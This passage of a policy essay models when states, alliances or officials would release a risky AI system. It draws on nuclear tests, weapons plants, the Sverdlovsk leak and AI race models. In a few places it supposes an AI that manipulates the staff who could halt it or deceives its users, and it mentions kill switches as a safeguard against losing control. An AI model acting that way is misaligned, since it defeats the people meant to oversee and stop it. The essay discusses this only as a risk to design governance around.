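So the United States counted about 14% of the total losses when it counted only its own. A state that bore 14% of the harm in the running example would have a threshold of 2.9%. The $7 figure is doubtful. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Didn’t Use Best Available Science* reports that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, objected that nobody had built the economic models to estimate the harm to a single country.

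The administration also began using a 7% discount rate alongside the 3% rate, and Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, gives the resulting range as $1 to $7. At 7%, harm fifty years away counts for about a seventh as much as it does at 3%. This would matter for AI mainly if the damage built up slowly.

One argument for looking at domestic harm comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which says that Americans bear the cost of American emission rules and should be able to see what they gain. Officials could say the same about delaying an AI release, since the country that waits gives up the early benefits while foreigners share in the safety.

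Governments do sometimes count harm to foreigners, however. The federal estimates included harm abroad for seven years, and GAO found that the American states it examined, including California and New York, based their own estimates largely on those earlier federal ones. But a single order from a new president was enough to reverse the federal practice.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off its most powerful nuclear explosion, a test called Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The yield was 15 megatons, more than two and a half times what the scientists expected (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Castle Bravo*, 2017). Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours. According to the official history, Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013), about 665 islanders received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for a weapons laboratory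 and a defence agency, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

More than 230 people, including 28 American service personnel, had to leave their atolls, and Rongelap became uninhabitable, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. The journalist Andrew Daniels writes that Rongelap's people went home in 1957 and left again in 1985 after learning that the atoll was still contaminated.

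The United States had a formal duty to these islanders, because it had governed the Marshall Islands under a United Nations trusteeship since 1947. But they had no vote in American elections and no power to stop a test. In 1946 the Navy had asked the 162 people of Bikini to leave. Kunkle and Ristvet write that the island's leaders agreed in discussions, but that under Marshallese custom they had no way to refuse. By early 1948 the people of Bikini were starving on the atoll where the Navy had resettled them.

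The planners who chose the Pacific wanted a sheltered anchorage, mild weather, a bomber base within 1,000 miles and a remote place with few or no inhabitants. A planner who valued every life equally might also have looked for a remote place, so the choice doesn't show that they meant to spare Americans. The United States tested bombs in Nevada too, although one it dropped there in 1951 had only about a thousandth of Bravo's yield. The case is better evidence that a state will take a serious risk with people who cannot hold it to account, even when it has accepted responsibility for them.

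The US government did face some of the consequences. The fallout also struck a Japanese fishing boat, and the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and pressure to ban nuclear tests. That pressure could influence later tests, but it came too late to protect the islanders from this one.

An AI system could pose a similar problem if a government built it for use abroad. Armed forces that used it only to attack foreign networks might expect most of the damage from a malfunction to stay abroad. If 5% of the harm in the running example fell at home, the state would bear 500 and its threshold would be 8%.

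### What an alliance adds

The economist Scott Barrett published an influential model of environmental treaties in 1994. In his model, the countries that sign a treaty choose their pollution cuts to serve their joint interest, so each counts the damage its pollution does to the other members but ignores the damage to countries that have not signed. A treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

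A simplified version with ten identical countries shows why this is difficult. Each unit of pollution cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2. A country on its own cuts one unit, because it ignores the benefit to the other nine. In a treaty with four members, each would cut four units and net 14. But a member that left would net 15.5 instead, since it would still benefit from the other countries' cuts while cutting only one unit itself. The treaty shrinks to three members, each of which would net 11.5 whether it stayed or left. Barrett concluded more generally that treaties that must enforce themselves attract many members mainly when cooperation achieves little.

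A country that holds back a dangerous AI system makes a sacrifice that also protects other countries, as it does when it cuts pollution. But an AI alliance might be more stable than this comparison suggests, because few partners could build a leading system alone and members would get benefits that outsiders would not. Under Forethought's proposal, members could buy the most advanced chips, while countries that refused to stop their own largest training runs would lose all AI-related trade.

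New members make an alliance more cautious only if they add proportionally more harm than benefit, which lowers its threshold. In the running example, the allies add 20 of benefit and 2,500 of harm, so their own threshold would be 0.8%, and they lower the alliance's from 1.6% to 1.2%. If they gained and lost in the same proportion as the United States, the threshold would stay at 1.6% however many joined. Populous countries with small AI industries would probably lower it most, but both proposals start with rich democracies and chip producers, which stand to gain a great deal from AI.

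The alliance matters more when one state's gain is another's loss. Suppose an early release would also let American companies take 35 of business from companies in allied countries, adding no value to the world as a whole. Washington alone would count a gain of 75 and have a threshold of 3%. For the alliance, the American gain and the allied loss would cancel out, leaving its threshold at 1.2%. If the 35 came from countries outside the alliance, its threshold would rise to 1.9%. An alliance can therefore remove the reward for rushing ahead of a partner but only reduce the reward for rushing ahead of an outsider.

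### Whether partners could stop a release

The alliance's threshold is 1.2% if whoever decides adds up every member's gains and losses. In practice, whether they do so would depend on who has a vote. Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state and votes weighted by funding, but thinks each risks gridlock or the United States being outvoted. He therefore expects Washington to decide and only consult its partners. If Washington counted only American gains and losses, the threshold would be 1.6%, the same as for a national project.

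The partners would still have some leverage. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, Taiwan makes the chips, and Britain and Canada have many AI researchers. If the United States lost cooperation worth 10 by releasing against their wishes, its gain would fall from 40 to 30 and its threshold to 1.2%. But their threat to leave would be weaker once a model was ready, because leaving would mostly hinder work on the next one. Belfield himself doubts that the East Asian partners could manage without American protection against China.

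MacAskill would give the partners a formal say. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone, but deployment would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need nearly 15 percentage points more of the vote and the support of five of the eight other founders, so any four of those eight could block a release.

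The draft treaty in the appendix is weaker because it leaves out the second condition. It ties votes to shares in the project and reserves 23% of the shares for later members, including companies, but companies cannot vote. If companies bought all of those shares, the United States, with 52% of the shares, would have 67.5% of the votes. It could then deploy a model without any ally's support, and the allies could object but not veto it. This may be a mistake in what MacAskill calls work in progress.

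If the allies had a real veto, the alliance could be more cautious than its combined losses justify. At a risk of 1%, the United States would expect to gain 40 and lose 25, while its allies would expect to gain 20 and lose 25. The allies would refuse, since they accept a risk of at most 0.8%. The United States could offer them 10 for their approval, and both sides would expect a net gain. The alliance's threshold would stay at 0.8% unless such bargaining succeeded, which would return it to 1.2%.

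MacAskill also wants physical safeguards in case the United States ignores the vote. Half of the data centres would be outside the country, each founder's leaders would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

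His precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed a further 12.5% for important decisions. For some of these, including launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so if those three sided with the United States, the European members could delay a launch but not block it.

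Members took most decisions unanimously, and a later agreement capped the American share at 40%. This is some evidence that the United States would share control of a valuable technology, but weaker evidence that it would share control of AI, where far more would be at stake. MacAskill's treaty would also begin with interim rules that could last until five years after AGI arrives, so the most dangerous releases might come before a later agreement could limit the American share.

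### The costs of joint control

Deadlock, like bureaucratic delay, can hold up a system that defends hospitals against cyberattacks as easily as a dangerous one. Forethought also warns that bureaucracy might cause the project to fall behind or to lose control of its AI through incompetence. Withdrawing a model is not on the draft treaty's list of major decisions, so the United States could keep a faulty model running with its 52%, and the allies would have to use the kill switches to stop it.

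Partners in an alliance may each do less to prevent a catastrophe because they share responsibility for it. Suppose an independent review costs 2 and would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It would save the alliance an expected 5, but a partner that bears 500 of the 5,000 in harm would save only 0.5, so it would leave the review to someone else. A common budget could pay for the review, though each government might still assume that another had studied the results. Belfield, by contrast, thinks partners would insist on seeing and discussing evidence, which would make it harder for one leader to take a very risky decision. That seems plausible if the partners have their own experts, and less so if they depend on Washington's.

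More partners also mean more people who could leak or steal the model, and a thief would release it according to his own interests. Belfield recalls Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who spied for the Soviet Union inside the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Bostrom thinks protecting secrets could be daunting even in a coalition limited to allies. Belfield would keep the computers in the United States under American guard. That arrangement is probably safer than MacAskill's plan to spread them among the founders, but it would leave the allies with no physical means of stopping a release.

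An allied project might also reach dangerous systems earlier. MacAskill favors funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to build a lead big enough to allow a pause. He accepts that this would speed up development. The project could then test each system for longer than a company would and still release it sooner.

MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own improvement only modestly. He also gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If those incentives are enough, companies already have much of the motive for care that a change of owner was meant to provide.

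### Spreading ownership without a state project

Bostrom proposes another way to take more people's losses into account. In his open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, with perhaps no more than 20% going to any one country. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom argues that this would be quicker to set up than a new international body because it relies on existing company law.

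Shareholders also have homes, pensions and families that a catastrophe could destroy. Bostrom expects an AGI company to give these interests more weight than an ordinary company does. If the company had owners all over the world and served all their interests, its threshold could come close to the world's. But a shareholder with a millionth of the votes has little reason to study a release decision, and three large fund managers already control about a quarter of the votes in the S&P 500. The people who run the company might still pay most attention to its share price.

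Besides shareholders, Bostrom relies on the host government, which could forbid a release or halt development until the company met the government's safety standards. If that government were the United States, it would still bear only American losses, and American officials would decide how much weight to give them.

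## Whether the officials who decide feel the cost, and what secrecy changes

In the running example, a state that counted the full national harm of 2,500 would release a system only if the probability of catastrophe was below 1.6%. But the minister who signs the release order does not personally bear all of that harm. Suppose the minister takes full credit for the national benefit of 40 but feels only 5% of the harm, or 125. The minister's threshold is then 40 ÷ 125, or 32%, which is 20 times the state's. A minister who felt less than 3.2% of the harm would be less cautious than the company, whose threshold is 50%.

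The 5% is invented, but a figure that low is plausible. Suppose a dangerous system is equally likely to cause its catastrophe at any time in the 20 years after its release, and the minister will leave office in four. Only a fifth of the expected harm falls within the minister's term. If the minister can shift three-quarters of the blame for that onto predecessors, contractors and scientists, the minister feels only a twentieth of the total. If the system would instead fail within weeks, all the harm would fall within the term, so the minister would feel a quarter of it, or 625, and have a threshold of 6.4%.

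Officials can also feel too little of the benefit. A minister who felt 5% of both the benefit and the harm would have the same threshold as the state, 1.6%. Drug regulators may feel more of the harm than the benefit, because patients harmed by an approved drug are easier to identify than those who died waiting for a good one. An official who felt 5% of the benefit and 25% of the harm would have a threshold of 0.32% and would be more cautious than the world should want. A leader who has staked their reputation on a national AI project is probably closer to the minister than to the regulator, since a successful launch would bring a lot of public credit.

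Company managers don't feel all of their company's loss either. But many own shares in the company, which fall in value if it does badly, while ministers own nothing comparable.

### What voters reward

The best evidence on how elections affect how carefully officials act comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined data on federal spending in 3,141 American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences, and measured how each county's vote changed as federal spending there changed, allowing for national swings.

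Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on the vote, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that the average dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. A further dollar might achieve less, because governments tend to pay for the most urgent projects first. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

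The study's own tests gave little support to blaming short terms of office or impatient voters. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, and voters ignored even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. If the same holds for AI, longer terms of office would do little to make leaders careful. Delaying a dangerous release benefits everyone a little, but no voter receives a payment or sees the disaster that was avoided.

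Voters sometimes support prevention. The United States spent heavily on airport security after the attacks of September 2001, and passengers see that security every time they fly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% named them as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a fall.

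The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports 2022 research finding that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators think. A leader who explained why a release had to wait might therefore lose less support than expected. But officials act on what they believe voters want, so underestimating that interest can do the same damage as voters' real indifference would.

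### Who pays after an accident

On 16 April 1947 a cargo ship carrying about 2,300 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser caught fire and exploded in the harbour of Texas City, Texas. The explosion and the fires that followed killed nearly 600 people. Contractors had made the fertiliser under a US government programme to help occupied Germany, Japan and Korea grow food, though this cargo was bound for France.

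A state can normally rely on sovereign immunity, but the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 let people sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence. About 300 lawsuits followed the explosion, claiming a total of $200 million. In a test case, the trial judge found that the government had been negligent in how it made, packed and labelled the fertiliser.

The victims lost four to three in the Supreme Court in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953). The Act excludes claims about a "discretionary function", and the majority held that this exclusion covered the officials' plans for the fertiliser programme, including the details of manufacture, even if those plans were careless. It also held that the Act did not allow strict liability. Congress later passed a special law that paid about $17 million to some 1,400 claimants, although it had no legal duty to do so.

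Later courts have read the exclusion more narrowly, but it would probably still cover a decision to release an AI system after weighing its military value against its dangers. The Act also rules out claims that arise in foreign countries, as well as punitive damages, which Weil's scheme for near misses depends on.

When victims do win, the money usually comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that Congress created in 1956. The agency at fault generally keeps its own budget. The economist János Kornai observed a related problem in socialist Hungary, which he called the soft budget constraint. Managers of state firms could take on bad projects because the government would cover their losses. The managers of a state AI laboratory might expect the same. The state can compensate victims far better than a start-up can, but this does not deter the laboratory's managers if they bear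 none of the cost.

Hiring companies to do the work would not necessarily bring back the threat of lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act, which shields nuclear power companies, also protects the contractors that run the government's own nuclear sites. The government promises to pay damages they would otherwise owe, even for gross negligence. In 2005 Congress capped these payments at $10 billion, to rise with inflation. A 1958 law lets defence agencies make similar promises for other unusually hazardous work, so an AI project might not need new legislation.

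These indemnities matter because the proposed AI projects would rely on contractors. Belfield's allied project is a partnership with the leading companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the US government could, without nationalising companies, use the Defense Production Act to make them accept contracts, though the Act's reach is disputed.

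Under such a contract, the minister would decide whether to release the system, but the company would run the tests and report the results. Suppose the company in the running example would earn 2 for delivering a system on time, and an indemnity cut its possible loss from 10 to 2. It would then break even by recommending a system that was certain to fail. The government could restore some of the company's incentive to be careful by penalizing careless work. Since 1988 the Department of Energy, which owns the American nuclear weapons plants, has had the power to fine many of its contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules.

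### What governments spend on AI safety

If officials acted on the harm that a catastrophe would do to their country, governments would probably spend a lot to prevent one. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much would be worth spending. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, models a typical American who can give up some consumption now to reduce a one-time risk of extinction about ten years away. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

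*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk itself, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of an average American's consumption. If the risk is 1% and *η* is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, and the best share is slightly below that.

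Jones's full model allows for diminishing returns to spending. His baseline assumes that half of the 1% risk is avoidable and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These results place no value on future generations, so even a government that cared only about its living citizens would have reason to spend.

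Actual spending on reducing existential risk from AI is far below 1% of American GDP. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, puts that 1% at about $300 billion and cites an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million on this work in 2024. His estimate comes from databases of grants, so it probably misses much of what companies and governments do with their own staff.

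A government's own testing budget is a more direct comparison. The US centre that tests advanced AI models, now called CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One percent of American GDP is 30,000 times the centre's budget. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain spends about 60 times as much as the United States, but British spending is still only around 0.002% of GDP. AI companies fund some of Britain's research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announces £5.6 million from OpenAI for the Alignment Project, which the British AI Security Institute leads.

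The US government can find money for AI when it wants the benefits. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports a pledge 500 times the testing centre's annual budget.

Other American agencies also pay for safety research, but they would have to spend thousands of times as much as the centre to come near Jones's figures. This shortfall is fairly strong evidence that officials do not automatically act on a risk just because their country bears it, but weaker evidence about how they would handle a release. Nobody has shown how to spend $300 billion a year usefully on AI safety, and a government can also reduce the risk by making developers wait, which reduces output instead of using public money.

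Jones's own benchmark is of that kind. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. But people were already dying by then, and a decision to hold back an AI system may have to come before anyone has died.

### How secrecy affects a release

Secrecy can cause a bad release even if the minister feels the entire national loss. Suppose the real probability of catastrophe is 3%, but the project estimates it at 1% because its tests miss a fault. A state that accepts a risk of up to 1.6% would release the system by mistake. Outside experts might have found the fault, but they can't examine a system they don't know exists. Other laboratories might have found the same fault earlier and kept it secret too.

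If secrecy rules let only people inside an agency see the test results, the agency that wants the release also decides whether the evidence is good enough. And if a mistake stays secret until the minister has retired, the minister escapes most of the blame. Halving the minister's share of the harm, from 5% to 2.5%, would raise the threshold from 32% to 64%, above the company's 50%.

The Trump administration has begun to treat AI safety more as a matter of national security. In October 2026 it put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was presenting model safety as needing executive discretion and secrecy. The testing centre has also stopped publishing its research.

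### The American nuclear weapons plants

The United States has run a large, dangerous and secret technology programme, its nuclear weapons programme, for decades. The government owned the weapons plants, and contractors operated them. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both produced the weapons and set the safety rules for producing them. Congress gave civilian reactors a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in the 1970s, but the weapons plants passed to what became the Department of Energy and largely continued to regulate themselves.

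Hanford, in Washington state, made plutonium from 1944 until 1987, including the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The plant released more than 700,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, most of it before 1948, compared with about 15 curies from the accident at Three Mile Island. The iodine settled on pasture, passed into milk and collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank it. Hanford's staff secretly measured the contamination on nearby vegetation but did not warn the farmers.

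One release, the Green Run of December 1949, was a deliberate experiment. Operators processed uranium fuel that had cooled for about 16 days instead of the usual three months or so. They wanted to create a plume like those they expected from Soviet plants so they could test instruments for detecting them. The experiment released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine over towns and farms. People living there learned of it in 1986, 37 years later, after local activists and journalists had pressed the Department of Energy to publish 19,000 pages of records. By then, few of the people who approved the experiment still held jobs they could lose.

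How much illness the iodine caused is uncertain. A large federal study found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, though the doses were hard to reconstruct so long afterwards. The damage to the site is clearer. Hanford still has 177 underground tanks that held about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste when production ended, and dozens have probably leaked. In 1973 one tank lost 115,000 gallons over several weeks before anybody acted on the readings that showed its level falling.

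The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium cores for bombs. A fire there in 1957 burned through the filters that were supposed to keep plutonium inside the building. The Commission investigated in secret and told the public little. In 1969 a second fire spread through another building, where the plant was still using combustible shielding around its plutonium.

After the second fire, Edward Martell, a chemist at a civilian research centre in Colorado, tested the soil outside the fence and found plutonium. The Commission confirmed his finding but explained that most of the plutonium came from leaking waste drums and the earlier fire. Martell had been wrong about the main source because he did not know about these earlier releases, which had left local people living beside plutonium for years.

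Self-regulation broke down in the late 1980s. After the Chernobyl accident, the Department of Energy asked the National Academies to review its weapons reactors. Their 1987 report found that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems and lacked the expertise to check their work. In 1988 a congressional inquiry made public a list of 30 serious incidents at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, some of them decades old. Congress also created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to inspect the weapons plants. In June 1989 the FBI, another federal agency, raided the department's Rocky Flats plant.

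Rockwell, the contractor at Rocky Flats, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individuals. Neighbours sued Rockwell and its predecessor, Dow, in 1990. The case was settled in 2016 for $375 million, which the government paid under its Price-Anderson indemnities. The clean-up of Rocky Flats took until 2005 and cost about $7 billion. The Department of Energy estimates that the work left at the remaining sites will cost more than $500 billion, with Hanford accounting for the largest part.

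The case bears on the third premise because nearly all of this harm fell on Americans. The country whose government ran the plants suffered the illness and the contaminated land and paid the bill, but the officials in charge bore very little of this. Secrecy was only one cause; the officials were also under the pressure of a war and then an arms race, and early on they knew less about radiation. Private chemical companies also polluted heavily in those decades, so the case does not show that a private owner would have done better.

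### Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. His account is second-hand, and Russia has never published a full investigation.

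Doctors in the city mistook some early cases for pneumonia and did not confirm anthrax until an autopsy about a week after the release. Inhaled anthrax usually kills once symptoms are severe, but antibiotics taken early can prevent the illness. Victims continued to fall ill for about six weeks, so a warning on the first day could have saved many of them. Local health officials gave out antibiotics and vaccines only after people had started to die.

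The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. Some foreign scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the explanation plausible. But two local pathologists had hidden notes and tissue samples, which later showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by Meselson visited the city and in 1994 published a map of where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line.

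The Soviet Union had a particular reason to lie, since it had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and a lawful AI project would have less to hide. Soviet officials also faced no free elections or independent press. The American weapons plants are therefore a better guide to how a democracy might run a secret AI project, but Sverdlovsk is a clearer example of secrecy causing deaths within days.

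### The case for some secrecy

A government cannot publish everything about a dangerous AI system. Anyone who stole the model could release it without testing it, so secrecy that prevented a theft could prevent a careless release. The US naval reactor programme suggests that secret government programmes can be safe.

Companies have secrets too. They can use a new model internally without telling anyone, and the Associated Press points out that they can limit what independent evaluators see or stop working with those evaluators. But an employee who reveals a company secret usually risks being fired and sued, while one who reveals classified information can go to prison. Courts can also order a company to hand over its records more easily than they can make a government disclose military secrets.

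A project could keep the model secret without hiding how dangerous it is. A Soviet spy would have learned little about how to build a bomb from the plutonium in the soil outside Rocky Flats. A test showing that an AI model deceives its users may likewise reveal little about how to copy it, and other laboratories could use the warning. Some results would be harder to share. A detailed account of how a model helped design a virus might help an attacker, so a government would need inspectors cleared to read it.

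### Safety features for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development, but proposes how it could reduce the dangers if it did. Four of the proposal's seven parts deal with what officials know and who can stop them.

Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities every quarter, whenever the project increased its computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Urgent warnings would go to the president and the project's board through a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies use for emergencies. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

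Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that staff who disagree with their managers could take their case to a panel of experts from outside their chain of command. They could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them, and they could appeal. She takes the idea from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and prefers it to channels that only record complaints. She also wants stronger legal protection. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to prove for a risk nobody has seen before, so she suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

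Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, just as a Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. The colleague designated to carry out the order would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A saboteur could misuse this power, so senior staff would have to approve any pause longer than about an hour, and the board would have the final say.

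The board would also have to approve each major step in advance, including the first use of a model inside the project, and the riskiest steps would need more than a simple majority. For each approval, staff would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe but have no say in how to respond, so its members would have less reason to adjust the estimate to suit the plan. Another team would check whether the safety methods worked.

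In the running example, this would take the decision away from a minister with a threshold of 32%. If the board refused every release with a risk above 1%, the minister's incentives would matter much less. Board members would feel no more of the national loss than the minister does, but the public would judge them on safety, as it judges a drug regulator, and they would get little credit for a launch.

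The nuclear weapons plants show why an AI board's powers would have to be binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They must be experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. In 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access to information and staff, and Congress had to strengthen the board's rights the following year. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that Congress give an AI board the power to forbid a training run or the use of a model.

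A president can still weaken such a body by choosing or removing its members. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies from within, and in June he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Associated Press reports that the director of the AI testing centre also lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and that the replacement resigned a few months later.

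In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might bring the centre more attention and money, as its defenders say, but it would also put the testers closer to the people who want American AI to stay ahead. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. That would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, though a legal basis did not protect the inspectors general.

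Even an independent board would find it hard to say when an advanced system was safe enough. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. The board would then have to defend a long delay without being able to say when it would end. She also warns that fear of being overtaken by an adversary could make the project accept more risk when tests were inconclusive, and could influence the board's own judgement of what is safe.

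## How rivalry between states creates urgency

A government that would bear the whole national loss from a catastrophe may still release a system early if it fears that a foreign rival will release one first. The rival doesn't make a catastrophe any less harmful, but it gives the government more to lose by waiting.

In the running example, the state gains 40 from an early release and would lose 2,500 in a catastrophe, so its threshold is 1.6%. Suppose it also believes that the first country with such a system will gain a lasting military lead worth 1,000, and that six more months of testing would raise the chance of a rival getting there first by 20 percentage points. Avoiding that delay is worth another 200, which raises the state's total gain from early release to 240 and its threshold to 9.6%, six times as high as before.

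An alliance with a safe lead has less reason to hurry. If the same six months raised the rival's chance by only 5 percentage points, being first would add 50 to the alliance's gain of 60, and its threshold would rise from 1.2% to 2.2%. The world's threshold stays at 1% in both cases, because what one country gains from a military lead is offset by what another loses.

Rivalry would have to be much stronger to make the state as reckless as the company, whose threshold is 50%. Being first would have to add 1,210 to the state's gain, about 30 times what it gains otherwise. But much weaker rivalry could have nearly the same effect if officials discount the harm. A minister who felt the whole gain of 240 but only 500 of the national loss, a fifth of the total, would have a threshold of 48%.

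These calculations assume that the threat from the rival is fixed. In a race, each side's haste also gives the other a reason to hurry, and several researchers have tried to work out how strong this effect can become.

### A race in which everyone shares the disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model that much later work starts from. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If *μ* is large, capability matters more to winning than reducing safety does.

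A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

So every team already suffers the disaster, just as the argument for state ownership wants the developer to, and the teams cut safety anyway. Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01 ÷ *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the cost balance at

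*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Two bitter enemies with a *μ* of 1 would each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives an even chance of disaster. The table shows the chance of disaster in this case and some others, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
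|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous, while a greater role for skill makes it safer. The one exception is that extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks.

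"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build AI first. Its most surprising result is that disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If enmity is at its maximum of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, or an 80% chance of disaster. A government whose spies report that a rival is close behind has the same reason to stop testing.

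The model also assumes that, for bitter enemies, a disaster is no worse than losing. If a disaster were worth −1 instead of 0, reducing safety would hurt each team twice as much, and the two enemies in the table's first row would choose complete safety as long as they knew nothing about capability. The model shows that sharing the harm does not stop teams from cutting corners, but it does not show whether a large enough harm would.

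### The suicide region

David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that even a much larger harm would make no difference. He analyses a preemption game, in which each player may move early just to stop the other from moving first.

Two states compete to deploy AGI. It is worth *V* to them in total, and deploying it first costs *I*. It is safe with probability *π*, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is unsafe, both states lose *D*. The state that comes second gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The expected payoffs are

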